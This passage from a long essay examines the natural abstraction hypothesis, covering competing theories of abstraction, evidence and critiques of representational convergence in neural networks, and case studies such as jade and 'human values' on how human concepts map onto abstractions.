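In the second example, again with a million repetitions, Hu's measure does rank one description above the other. M and D have no excess, while X1 and X2 each contain the whole state and so have an excess of 2 million bits. Natural latents and condensation don't rank the two descriptions. The results differ because the theories divide different things. Wentworth treats X1 and X2 as observations and what they have in common as the abstraction, whereas Hu would treat X1 and X2 as the concepts and any overlap between them as waste.

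The most obvious split with no excess puts all of experience into one concept and leaves the other empty. Hu acknowledges this and argues that the split wouldn't survive competition, because a second concept that compressed some of the data better could take over that data. This is plausible for experience with compressible patterns, but it doesn't help with the coins. Hu also proves that only finitely many splits have an excess below any given limit. For a limit of L bits, the bound on the number of splits is roughly 2^L times some power of K(I). For a string of several million bits, even the first power allows millions of splits.

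Communication may narrow the choice. Hu proposes that one agent can give another a small seed, called a ground, from which the second agent grows the same concept by the same procedure. If two agents are watching a video of a cat, one could outline the cat in the first frame. They could then agree on what "the cat" covers, because its appearance in that frame helps predict which later patches belong to it. This depends on the seed helping to predict the rest of the concept. Someone who receives the first 100 results of A as a seed learns nothing about the other 999,900, so they can't tell which later results belong with the seed.

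Hu's methods for text still rely partly on the user to set the number of abstractions. In the simplest one, the user chooses the number of groups in advance, and each new text goes to the group whose members best help a language model predict it. Another version trains a small add-on to the language model for each group, but in practice one add-on sometimes ends up with nearly all the texts. Hu's remedy is to merge that add-on into the shared model and repeat the process with new ones, so that they capture structure the shared model hasn't yet learned.

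## Abstractions defined by what learners converge on

Natural latents, condensation and Hu's competing concepts are all accounts of how best to summarise a body of observations. Another approach starts from learners and calls an abstraction natural if most of them end up using it. This avoids having to choose the parts of a system in advance, but it still requires deciding which learners count and how closely they must agree. If they do agree, it may be because they share the same world or only because they resemble each other.

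### Four standards

In December 2022, Charlie Steiner noticed that he had been using "natural abstraction" for anything that a wide variety of agents would find useful. The term could instead mean only abstractions that an agent needs to do a task. For example, knowing which way is north helps most delivery drivers, but a driver who has memorised every route doesn't need it.

Wentworth replied that he usually meant something between usefulness and indispensability. For him, an abstraction is natural if distributed systems produced by local selection pressures converge on it. Selection is local when a system changes in small steps and keeps the ones that help. Evolution works roughly this way, and so does gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. He considered this standard stronger than usefulness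 because small steps don't lead to every useful structure.

By a fourth standard, proposed in a reply to Steiner, an abstraction is more natural the more strongly learning algorithms favour it, averaged over the algorithms that can learn about our universe with reasonable amounts of data, time and memory. Each algorithm is weighted in inverse proportion to its efficiency. Taken literally, this gives the least efficient algorithms the most weight, which may be the opposite of what was intended.

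These standards don't form a single scale from weak to strong. Suppose a machine receives 1,000 random bits and has to report whether a secret set of 100 of them contains an odd number of ones. It can't do this reliably without tracking exactly that property, so the property is indispensable for the task. But a rule that uses only 99 of the right bits is correct just half the time, so a network that learns in small steps gets no sign that it is close, and gradient descent fails in practice on problems like this. A program that solves simultaneous equations can find the set from slightly more than 1,000 examples. An abstraction can therefore be indispensable for a task even though local selection never finds it. How natural it is by the fourth standard depends on how much weight that standard gives the equation solver.

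If an abstraction has to be indispensable for a task, then measuring how well a network does the task shows whether the network has it. If it only has to be useful, a good score is weak evidence, because the network may have done the task another way.

### A learner that has stopped looking

Steiner thought that networks would often learn one way to solve a problem and never learn a second. Suppose a network learns to tell ambulances from delivery vans, and every ambulance in its training photographs has both flashing lights and writing on the side, either of which is enough to identify it. In standard training, the size of the correction from each photograph is proportional to the probability the network assigned to the wrong answer. That probability might fall from about 0.5 at the start to 0.001 once the network has learned to use the lights. Each correction is then only 1/500 as large,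 and the network may never learn to use the writing. Researchers call this gradient starvation. Another network with different random starting values may learn to use the writing first and never learn to use the lights, in which case both networks classify every photograph correctly but use different abstractions.

Steiner called such learners lazy. He thought people were lazy too, and expected both people and networks to miss a sizeable fraction of the abstractions that most agents would find useful. Encouraging a network to explore may help, but a network that finds a better method can forget the old one. He thought laziness also had benefits, since it saves computation and keeps networks away from strange solutions that a more thorough search might find.

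The problem doesn't arise for indispensable abstractions, because a learner can't succeed at the task until it has found them. But Steiner guessed that the indispensable abstractions for dealing with people are basic ones such as "discrete object", not anything as specialised as human values.

His argument is weaker for learners that have more tasks. A network that also has to recognise parked ambulances with their lights off, and ambulances on nights too dark to read the writing, needs to use both the lights and the writing. If this is typical, learners that can do more should have more abstractions in common.

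### Similar circuits and similar neighbours

Chris Olah and colleagues, who study the insides of neural networks, had already proposed a similar idea in 2020. Under their universality hypothesis, analogous features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that stands for something, such as a curve at a certain angle, and a circuit is a group of connected features that computes something from them. Olah and colleagues based the hypothesis on evidence they called anecdotal. They had found a few simple features in several designs of image network, including networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

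Convergence may also not extend to more complicated features. Detecting edges and curves is close to the mathematically best way to encode small patches of any photograph, so it isn't surprising that many networks do it. The same argument doesn't apply to a feature for dogs. Researchers also tend to notice the features they recognise, and a list of those leaves out units that respond to odd combinations, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

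Some later studies found that powerful networks resembled each other more than weak ones did. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Huh and colleagues extended the idea to different kinds of data in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and improve, whether they learn from pictures, text or sound.

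A vision model and a language model have no units in common, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each model treats as similar. Take a collection of photographs with captions. For photograph number i, list the k other photographs that the vision model places nearest to it. Then list the k captions that the language model places nearest to the caption of photograph i. The score for this item is

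s(i) = (number of items on both lists) / k,

and the average over all items is called mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity. For instance, if the three nearest photographs to a red bus are a fire engine, a red van and a bus in Leeds, and the three nearest captions describe a tram, a coach and the same bus in Leeds, the score is 1/3. The original experiments used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and set k to 10. The score rose with the ability of the language model.

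### How much of the similarity is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two technical problems that can make networks look more alike than they are. First, larger networks represent each item with more numbers. If a model assigns thousands of numbers to each of only 1,024 items, some of those numbers will line up with another model's by chance. Second, larger networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 have 384 pairs of layers, and the best of 384 scores will be fairly high even if the networks have nothing in common.

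To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random one, then repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold that at most about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and count only the part of the real score above it as similarity. If the real score is 0.40, the threshold is 0.30 and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

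Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. CKA, a popular score, compares how the two models arrange the whole collection. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. As language models improved, the two models in a pair increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. The paper therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

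Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested the neighbour score in a larger collection. They kept the 1,024 original items but drew the neighbours from 15 million others. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which means the two models' lists shared 0.08 items on average instead of 1.35. In a small collection, the nearest thing to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models find it. In a large collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still agreed in the larger collection. The trend with language ability levelled off for recent models.

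The score between vision and language stayed stable when the lists of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of its size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also roughly the nearest 1%, which is enough to test whether two models match on broad categories, but not on anything finer. This explains why one team calls the surviving similarity local and the other calls it coarse. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the two teams have found the same overlap.

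*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that CKA and the neighbour score differ in more than scale, so the contrast between their results has more than one possible explanation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a proof that, if no two items are equally far from a third, two models' neighbour lists match at every length exactly when, for any items A, B and C, both models place A closer to B or both place A closer to C. Lists that match at one length are much weaker evidence of this agreement.

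Coarse agreement may be enough for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since two minds can both have the concept of a car and disagree about whether pose or make matters more. But a high neighbour score only means that cars lie near other cars in both models. It doesn't identify a variable for "car" in either model, or show that one model's variables can be computed from the other's.

### Convergence as in biology

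*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, proposes that learners develop similar abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments. It compares them to sharks and dolphins, which have very different ancestors but evolved similar shapes because both needed to swim fast and efficiently. The essay adds that convergence may depend on other features the learners happen to share. Squid also hunt in the sea, for example, but they have no backbone and look nothing like sharks.

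Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Computation always takes resources, so any learner benefits from short descriptions. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. Aliens of roughly human size would probably also have something like "liquid", "container" and "tool", and if they studied the Earth, "chair" and "money" too.

Even learners of the same design can learn different abstractions if only one is forced to compress its data. One experimenter trained networks to group passages of text, and reported that a network given a collection small enough to memorise reached 97% accuracy on it but learned nothing that carried over to new texts. A network of the same design, trained on a collection too large to memorise, reached only about 43%, but its groupings made sense for novels it had never processed.

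The essay's main example of dependence on design comes from image recognition. An ordinary classifier and a person both recognise a picture of an apple, but adding faint noise, barely visible to a person, can make the classifier confidently answer "toaster". The two abstractions agree on ordinary photographs but can differ on deliberately altered ones. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once and required the answers to be consistent. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, for instance, the attack coloured it green and added spikes.

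The essay concludes that learners converge on human-like abstractions of elephants, but only if their design treats different resolutions consistently. Another reading is that the new design may have supplied a fact about the world that the training data left out. Real animals look larger or smaller depending on their distance, while a photograph has only one resolution.

Wentworth's hypothesis combines two claims: that learners converge, and that the world supplies good summaries. The convergent version includes the first claim, but not as evidence for the second. Most experiments on neural networks support both versions equally. One commenter found the distinction unclear because nearly every learner is under pressure to predict well and save resources. If those pressures were enough for convergence, the two hypotheses would be hard to tell apart. If convergence needed more, the commenter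 thought, the hypothesis would lose the kind of strength that made it interesting.

Another commenter traced the difference to the idea of similarity. The RGB system describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. The greys (128, 127, 127) and (127, 128, 128) are almost identical in this system, but a system that uses hue puts them on opposite sides of the colour wheel, because one is very slightly red and the other very slightly cyan. So if concepts are clusters of similar things, a natural concept requires a natural way of measuring similarity. Someone pointed out in reply that information theory doesn't use distances. If points come from two sources, a reversible distortion may hide the clusters, but it preserves the information about which source each point came from.

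### The argument from different observers

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis have given several versions of an argument with three premises:

1. Which summary of a system is good depends on what one has to predict.
2. Agents differ in their senses, size and goals, so they have to predict different things.
3. The learners that researchers have compared are alike in many of these respects and learned from related data.

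The first two premises imply that very different agents may have reason to use different abstractions. All three together imply that the learners studied so far may have converged because they are similar.

Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, discussed the first premise with Wentworth, using the example of a gas. Soto suggested that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, and that an agent who cared about one molecule's exact position would have no use for it. Wentworth disagreed, and Soto objected that knowing the pressure wouldn't help the agent locate the molecule. Wentworth answered that chaos soon makes detailed observations of the molecule useless, so the agent can't predict the molecule's later position any better than someone who knows only the pressure, temperature and volume. Soto accepted this. They eventually agreed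 that an agent's senses determine what it can distinguish, that it can only choose which of this information to discard, and that an agent with different senses could have different summaries.

Which abstractions are useful to an agent also depends on the timescale over which it predicts. In ordinary air, a molecule collides with another roughly every tenth of a nanosecond. An agent that needed to predict only what happens before the next collision would track positions and velocities, and would have little use for temperature.

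Some critics argue that even the physics of gases depends on an observer's choices. To calculate the entropy of a classical gas, for example, an observer divides the possible positions and velocities into cells, and classical theory doesn't fix their size. The observer does have to choose a size, but changing it adds the same constant to the entropy of every state of the gas. Temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, so observers who choose different sizes still get the same temperature.

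Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* defends the second premise with a series of cases. In one, an agent with a black-and-white camera doesn't develop the concept of blue. Most defenders of the hypothesis would reply that the agent lacked the data, so Harwood also describes a case where two agents have the same view of the same world and the same memory limits, but different goals.

The two agents' world is a board of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white at random. The first agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The second scores points for black pixels in the central 4 × 4 square and white ones around the edge. Each needs a short program, so each should sort the pixels into the two groups that matter to it. The central square covers 8 of the 18 pixels in each half, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives 0 bits of information about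 whether it is in the square.

The board isn't a good test of definitions based on redundancy, though, because its pixels start out independent and share no information to summarise. Both groupings come from the scoring rules. A reader also pointed out that if both agents played on the same board, each would have to predict the other's moves and so would have a reason to learn the other's grouping.

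Wentworth told Harwood that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find systems with different goals, constraints or selection pressures that failed to converge. The systems would need to be in mostly the same environment and have fairly general abilities. He thought different senses only mean that convergence requires more ability. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful abstractions for them as their abilities grew. Deafblind people have learned to follow speech by resting their hands on a speaker's face and throat, though they share a brain design and a language with the speaker.

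He gave Soto a reason to expect general abilities to make goals matter less. If the players of a board game learn how to win only late in the game, they do best to start by gathering resources and information that would help with almost any way of winning. An agent in this position has a reason to learn many abstractions and to be able to pick up new ones as needed. It could do without them in principle, for instance by simulating every particle, but that would take an enormous amount of computation.

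Harwood had anticipated part of this answer with the example of honeybees, which dance to tell each other where to find nectar. People can understand the dance, but only because some of them wanted to and spent years studying it. Harwood argued that if one agent shares another's abstraction only after deliberately learning it, people should stop saying that agents "naturally converge". This seems right, because two agents could both be able to learn any natural abstraction on request and still use quite different ones most of the time. Wentworth's condition about general abilities also makes failures easy to explain away, as does the word "most" in the hypothesis.

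The evidence for the third premise is fairly strong. Vision models mostly learn from photographs that people took of things they found interesting, using cameras designed for human eyes. Language models learn from what the same sort of people wrote. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the similarity between two models also depends on the items researchers use to compare them, so the models alone are unlikely to explain it.

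Even the endpoint of Platonic convergence depends on the data. In an idealised case that Huh and colleagues analysed, learners measure the similarity of two things a and b by their pointwise mutual information,

log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

which compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose 1% of the photographs in a family archive contain a cake, 1% contain a wedding dress and 0.2% contain both. The value is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. In a bakery's archive, 50% might contain a cake, 0.1% a wedding dress and 0.05% both, which gives 0 bits. Ideal learners trained on the two archives would disagree about whether cakes and wedding dresses go together.

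Defenders can reply that learners would converge if they had enough varied data. Studies of chemical models offer some support. Models given molecules as strings of symbols, graphs or three-dimensional arrangements of atoms represent small molecules similarly, and models of the forces between atoms become more alike as they improve. People's choices about what to photograph can't explain these similarities, but shared training methods or chemists' choices about what data to collect still could.

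### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by keeping the world fixed and varying the learners. Ideally, the world would be a simulation simple enough to calculate its natural latents before training. The learners should have different designs, senses and goals, see separate samples of the world and face a wide range of tasks. There should also be other variables that predict equally well, like the products of a gear's speed and temperature. If nearly all the learners settled on the variables calculated in advance, this would be good evidence that the world was responsible. If they agreed only to the extent that their designs or data were similar, that would favour the convergent hypothesis.

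The experimenter should also train the same learners in a world that has no natural latents. If the learners still agreed there, natural latents couldn't be the reason for their agreement.

A further test would change the learners' goals gradually. Wentworth told Harwood that even narrow agents should use some subset of a discrete set of abstractions, not points along a continuous range. In the pixel game, for example, one could slowly shift the boundary between the pixels that should end up black and those that should end up white. If the agents' groupings shifted gradually too, goals would be shaping the abstractions directly. Groupings that stayed the same at first and then changed suddenly would support discreteness, but only in a world with some structure of its own, since independent pixels give an agent no reason to prefer one boundary to another.

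Existing work covers parts of this. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the comparison to networks that predict the results of actions, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines whether the factors that are supposed to make networks converge also make them more like brains. But language models learn from text that human brains produced, so a match between the two could come from that text or from those factors. Koepke and colleagues, who in effect varied the senses, may have the most informative result so far. Vision models matched each other at every scale tested, while vision and language models matched only on broad categories. The finer distinctions therefore seem to depend on the type of data. The broad categories appeared in both pictures and text, but people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so a fair test of those categories would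 need a learner whose data people had no part in choosing.

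## Whether one human concept is one abstraction or several

Wentworth's 2021 statement of the hypothesis implies that each everyday concept corresponds to one natural abstraction. This could be wrong even if people and machines share a discrete set of abstractions, because one human concept may cover two of them, or twenty. Human concepts seem to relate to abstractions in at least five ways, only one of which is one-to-one.

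### Five cases

Temperature is a simple case in which one human concept matches one abstraction. A cook who measures in Fahrenheit and a chemist who measures in kelvin write down different numbers, but each can convert the other's exactly, so they use the same abstraction.

Jade is the standard example of one concept that covers two kinds of thing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), notes that the word applies to two minerals with the same texture: jadeite, a compound of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Putnam thought that a word like "water" normally refers to whatever has the same hidden structure as the usual samples, even when the speaker knows no chemistry. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. On his view that liquid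 isn't water. But if both liquids had been plentiful on Earth, there would be two kinds of water, as there are two kinds of jade. So whether "water" covers one kind of thing, like "temperature", or several, like "jade", depends on what the liquid in our lakes is made of, and people can use the word for centuries without finding out.

Putnam also wrote that the Chinese don't recognise a difference between the two minerals. *contra to putnams twin earth* (2009), a blog post that draws on LaPorte's book *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, disputes this. It reports that when a large shipment of jadeite reached China near the end of the 18th century, people could feel that it was a different material. They called it "new jade", began calling nephrite "old jade", and used the new stone much as they had used the old. If this is right, they knew there were two materials and still had a use for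 a concept that covered both.

Kinds of snow are finer and coarser versions of one concept. A skier distinguishes powder, wet snow and crust, while a person with a shovel may only care whether there is snow on the path. The versions nest, since anyone who knows that a slope has powder on it also knows that it has snow on it. A few examples are often enough to tell which version a word refers to. Suppose the three kinds are equally common and a child hears "snow" four times, always about powder. If the word covered all three kinds and the examples were random, there would be only a 1 in 81 chance of this, so the child can reasonably conclude that "snow" means powder. (This works because the child is choosing from a short list. Four examples would not settle exactly how dry the snow has to be.)

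Jade nests too, because anyone who knows which mineral a stone is knows whether it is jade. But the same reasoning would have misled a Chinese buyer before the shipment of jadeite arrived. Having seen only nephrite jade, she would have concluded that "jade" meant nephrite. People then extended the word to jadeite.

Jade and snow differ only in degree. All snow is frozen water, so "snow" accounts for most of what the different kinds have in common, whereas "jade" leaves out the chemistry. Putnam thought there were "almost continuously many cases" of this sort. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turned out to have a single underlying cause, and others to be only clusters of symptoms.

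The rival definitions of a biological species don't nest. The International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) encyclopedia lists definitions based on reproduction, ecology, ancestry and overall similarity, among others. Until the 1990s, naturalists counted two kinds of British pipistrelle bat as one species. The bats look almost identical, but one kind calls at about 45 kilohertz and the other at about 55, and they rarely interbreed. A definition based on appearance puts them together, and one based on interbreeding separates them. Polar bears and brown bears look and live differently but can have fertile offspring together, so the same two definitions classify them the opposite way, and neither definition is a finer version of the other.

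According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on species, monists think biologists should look for the one correct definition. Pluralists reject this, but disagree about what the different definitions describe. Philip Kitcher combined pluralism with realism about species. *For Pluralism and against Realism about Species* (Stanford 1995) accepts the pluralism but treats species as ways of grouping organisms for study that depend on what biologists want to explain. If this view is right, one word can cover several useful abstractions even if some, or perhaps all, of them are not natural.

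In the last case, a word's meanings form a continuous range. Putnam notes that "water" can mean chemically pure water in one context and the stuff in Lake Michigan in another. A chemist, a brewer and someone filling a paddling pool each tolerate a different amount of impurity, and someone else could set the limit anywhere in between. Putnam mentions the philosopher Paul Ziff's suggestion that such words have a continuum of senses. For convenience, Putnam assumes that each word has a discrete set of senses, but he calls this a severe idealisation.

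Wentworth could reply that the abstraction is a single clump with a blurred edge. That is plausible for water, because most things people call water are almost entirely H₂O. It is less plausible for "tall". Adult heights have no gap between tall people and the rest, so the only natural abstraction here seems to be height itself, and the speaker has to choose the cutoff.

### Jade as a natural latent

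We can use the two conditions for a natural latent to check how many abstractions the word "jade" covers. Suppose a quarter of the stones in a crate are jadeite, a quarter are nephrite, and half are soapstone, a common imitation of jade. Someone takes out a stone and breaks it into two fragments, which are the parts X1 and X2.

Either fragment is enough to identify the mineral. Queensborough Community College's *Jade (Jadeite and Nephrite)* gives jadeite a density of 3.3 to 3.5 times that of water, and nephrite 2.90 to 3.02, so weighing a fragment in air and then in water tells them apart. Soapstone is soft enough to scratch with a knife. The fragments therefore share

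½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

of information about what they are made of. If they have nothing else in common, the mineral is a natural latent with zero error, because each fragment reveals it and it accounts for everything they share.

"Jade or not" is redundant, because either fragment settles it. But it isn't a mediator. A person who knows only that the stone is jade can still learn from the first fragment which mineral the second one is, so 1 bit stays shared. If the stone is soapstone, nothing stays shared. On average,

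I(X1; X2 | jade or not) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits.

Now suppose the owner takes the whole stone to two shops, and the parts are the prices they offer. Both shops offer the same for jadeite as for nephrite and much less for soapstone, and each adds its own random amount for haggling. The prices are related only because both depend on whether the stone is jade, so they are independent once that is known. They are also independent once the mineral is known, but if the stone is jade, neither price is enough to tell whether it is jadeite or nephrite.

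| Parts | Latent variable | Information still shared, in bits | Uncertainty left by one part, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fragments | Mineral | 0 | 0 |
| Two fragments | Jade or not | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two prices | Mineral | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two prices | Jade or not | 0 | 0 |

The natural latent is the type of mineral when the parts are the fragments, and whether the stone is jade when the parts are the prices. The stone and the two candidate abstractions are the same in both cases, and only the choice of parts differs.

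The numbers also depend on how common each mineral is. The University of Texas at Austin's *Jade (Jadeite, Nephrite)* states that most jade on the market is nephrite. If nephrite made up 90% of the jade in the crate, two fragments of a jade stone would still share 0.47 bits of information once someone knew the stone was jade. At 99% they would share only 0.08 bits, and "jade" would be a good approximate natural latent over fragments too. Jadeite would still be just as different from nephrite, but the error is an average over stones, so a rare kind adds little to it, however much that kind matters to someone.

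Jadeite does matter to buyers. According to *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, from the American Museum of Natural History (AMNH), some jadeite ends up as bathroom tile, while Imperial jade, which is rare, translucent and emerald green, sells for an extremely high price. Dealers judge both jadeite and nephrite mainly by colour and translucency. Real prices from two shops would therefore share information about quality, which varies more or less continuously, and knowing only whether a stone is jade would leave out much of that information. The label "jade" is a better summary for carvers. Both minerals are so tough that they rarely break under a hammer, so a carver who wants to cut fine details has little need to know which one she has.

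The label "jadeite" may also cover more than one abstraction. Lotus Gemology's *From Fei Cui to Jadeite and Back* explains that "jadeite" jade is a rock made of three minerals: jadeite, omphacite and kosmochlor. The grains are so small that ordinary laboratory instruments can't easily determine the mixture, and since July 2023 the laboratory has called all such jade by its traditional Chinese name, *fei cui*. If the proportions of the minerals vary from stone to stone, two fragments of one stone share information about those proportions that the label "jadeite" leaves out. A gemmologist with better instruments might then regard "jadeite" as a name for several materials, as a chemist regards "jade".

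### Several things called "human values"

Steiner argued that "human values" has the same problem. He worried that too many natural abstractions may fit the name, whereas people usually worry that human values may not be a natural abstraction at all. People describe one another in several ontologies, he argued, and more than one of them contains something called "human values". If any of these things is natural, it seemed just as plausible to him that nearly all of them are. Knowing that human values are natural would then not tell us which version somebody meant.

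Suppose Ana smokes and tells her friends that she wants to stop. An economist who looks at her receipts would conclude that she values cigarettes more than the money she spends on them. A friend would say that she values her health. A doctor might describe a craving she doesn't endorse. The economist can predict what she will buy next month, the friend can predict whether she will sign up for a class on quitting, and the doctor can predict how she will feel after a day without a cigarette.

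It is hard to deny that people use several ontologies like these. But this alone doesn't produce several abstractions, because two ontologies can express the same abstraction in different terms, as Fahrenheit and kelvin do with temperature. Steiner's argument works only if the ontologies differ in more than their terms. They do in Ana's case, because the economist explains what two months of receipts have in common, the friend explains what two conversations have in common, and neither could work out the other's variable without more information.

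In a discussion of how the hypothesis relates to Wittgenstein's philosophy of language, Wentworth wrote that looking at what people attach words to is useful for finding natural abstractions, but only as a rule of thumb. The same word can point to different natural abstractions in different contexts, and the hypothesis is about concepts, not words. On this view, the economist and the friend use one name for two concepts, so their disagreement isn't a counterexample to the hypothesis.

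This defends the hypothesis by accepting Steiner's premise. Someone who asks for help getting what Ana values has still used only the word, and a listener has to work out which concept it stands for. Another participant replied on Wittgenstein's behalf that the situations in which people talk also influence which concepts they use. If so, a speaker may choose the word before settling on one of the concepts.

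But moral disagreement doesn't necessarily mean there are more abstractions. One reader in the same discussion expected the hypothesis to hold for most subjects but not for morality, because there might be infinitely many valid moralities. Another had already distinguished the concepts people use to express norms from the norms they adopt. Two people who disagree about whether a tax is fair may mean the same thing by "fair". They would need to share that concept to be disagreeing about the same thing.

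Steiner's argument is weakest where it moves from one version of a concept being natural to nearly all versions being natural. One reply to him ranks abstractions by how strongly learning algorithms favour them and how simply efficient models of the universe represent them. If naturalness comes in degrees, AI systems would mostly use the most natural candidate, and the number of other candidates might not matter much. The reply also discusses "ideal values", the part of human values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. The reply's guess is that the most natural abstraction in this area is something like the minimal latent variables of these values, rather than the values themselves.

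A commenter couldn't see how this helped, because the reply seemed to concede that a system looking for the natural abstraction would learn something other than the values people want it to pursue, and then to conclude that there was no serious obstacle.

The commenter seems to be right, and for jade the most natural candidate is the wrong one. Philosophers have a separate literature on degrees of naturalness, which mostly follows David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* uses the example of "green" and "grue", where a thing is grue if it is green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before then. Lewis held that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of the most fundamental properties. By that standard, being jadeite is more natural than being jade, because the definition of jade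 has to describe two minerals. A system that always chose the most natural meaning nearby would interpret a request for jade as a request for one of the minerals.

Lewis's ranking differs slightly from the one in the reply to Steiner. Lewis thought that "green" would be more natural than "grue" even if no intelligent life had ever existed, while the reply's ranking depends on what learners favour. A learner trained on hammer tests might well favour "jade". But neither ranking depends on what the speaker meant.

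Steiner also gave little reason to think that nearly all the versions are natural if one is. The economist's variable could be natural while the friend's depended on the accidents of one friendship. But his conclusion only requires two versions to be natural, since naturalness then can't be used to choose between them. It would still rule out nearly all the other ways of summarising Ana, and Steiner accepted that the structure of the world would largely pick out what people want. The rest would depend on careful definitions and on high standards for telling good results from bad ones.

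### What counts as one concept

Whether Ana's friends and doctors share one concept of her values or have three depends partly on how one counts concepts.

One option is to count concepts by the abstraction they pick out. Each concept then corresponds to exactly one abstraction by definition, so no experiment could refute the correspondence, and it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. This way of counting also ignores differences that philosophers often care about. *Natural Properties* notes that some would distinguish the concept of a vixen from the concept of a female fox, even though both correspond to the same property, because a person could believe that there are vixens without believing that there are female foxes.

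Counting words is easier but less reliable. When a forecast says it is −10 °C but feels like −20 °C in the wind, "temperature" can refer to two quantities, one that determines whether a pond will freeze and one that matters for bare skin. A word can also change what it applies to without anyone noticing. According to AMNH, Spanish conquistadors called a green Mesoamerican stone *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin", because people wore it to cure colic, and a misprint in a French translation turned this into *jade*. By the mid-17th century the American sources had disappeared, and Europeans forgot the stone but applied its name to carvings from China. The American stone was jadeite, while the traditional Chinese carving material was nephrite. About two centuries later, in 1863, the chemist Augustin Damour showed that one Chinese carving was made of a different mineral, which he named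 jadeite.

Psychologists more often count mental representations. Machery, in *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010), summarises his book on the subject. He defines a concept of something as a body of information about it that is stored in long-term memory and comes to mind by default when a person sorts things, reasons or draws conclusions. He gives two signs that a person has two concepts of the same thing and not one:

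- Recalling one piece of information doesn't make it easier to recall the other. For instance, thinking of water as a clear liquid might not bring H₂O to mind.
- The two pieces of information lead to conflicting judgments, and the person treats neither judgment as overruling the other.

A person may believe both that grandmothers have grey hair and that they are mothers of parents. When she meets a young-looking grandmother, the second belief takes priority over the first, so both beliefs can belong to one concept.

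Machery thinks that people typically have at least three concepts of a category such as dogs. A prototype holds statistical information about what dogs are usually like, a set of exemplars holds memories of particular dogs, and a theory holds causal knowledge, such as why dogs bark. His main evidence is that each of the three best explains the results of some experiments on sorting and reasoning. He describes work by Barbara Malt in which people seemed to have both a theoretical concept of water, as anything made of H₂O, and a prototype based on where a liquid comes from, what it looks like and how people use it. He and Seppälä also gave people pairs of sentences, such as one saying that tomatoes are, in a sense, a fruit and another saying that they are, in a sense, not a fruit. Between 20% and 80% of participants accepted both sentences, depending on the pair.

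The tomato result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the phrase "in a sense" prompts people to look for a reading that makes each sentence true. Machery acknowledges that the result has several possible explanations, and says his evidence is tentative that the three bodies of knowledge conflict. Supporters of hybrid theories accept that people have prototypes, exemplars and theories, but consider them parts of one concept. Other philosophers have suggested that all three might implement the same, coarser concept.

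Machery draws the more radical conclusion that psychologists should stop using the word "concept", because the three kinds have too little in common. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Doing Without Concepts* finds that his discussion falls far short of supporting this. Another review, *Doing without concepts by Edouard Machery* (2010), argues that he multiplies concepts rather than eliminating them. The multiplication is what matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If Malt's participants have two concepts of water, the two can classify the same liquid differently, so one person may be using two abstractions under one word. But several representations can also pick out one abstraction. A woman's prototype of a dog, her memories of Rover and her theory of why dogs bark may all apply to the same animals.

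One can also count concepts by what people can do with them. In a reply to Machery, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed that having a concept of something just means being able to do something with respect to it that one can get right or wrong, such as avoiding it, naming it or reasoning about it. By this standard, the people who could feel the difference between old and new jade had a concept of each and a third for the uses the two stones shared, while a customer who can only tell jade from soapstone has one concept.

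So the same customer may have one concept of jade if we count words or abilities, and as many as three if we count representations. If we count abstractions, she may have one or two, depending on whether the parts are prices or fragments. Researchers can test Wentworth's claim that everyday concepts are natural abstractions only if they first count the concepts without referring to abstractions. Abilities are probably the best thing to count, because experimenters can measure them in both people and machines without assuming that the two store information in similar ways.

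### Choosing what to leave out

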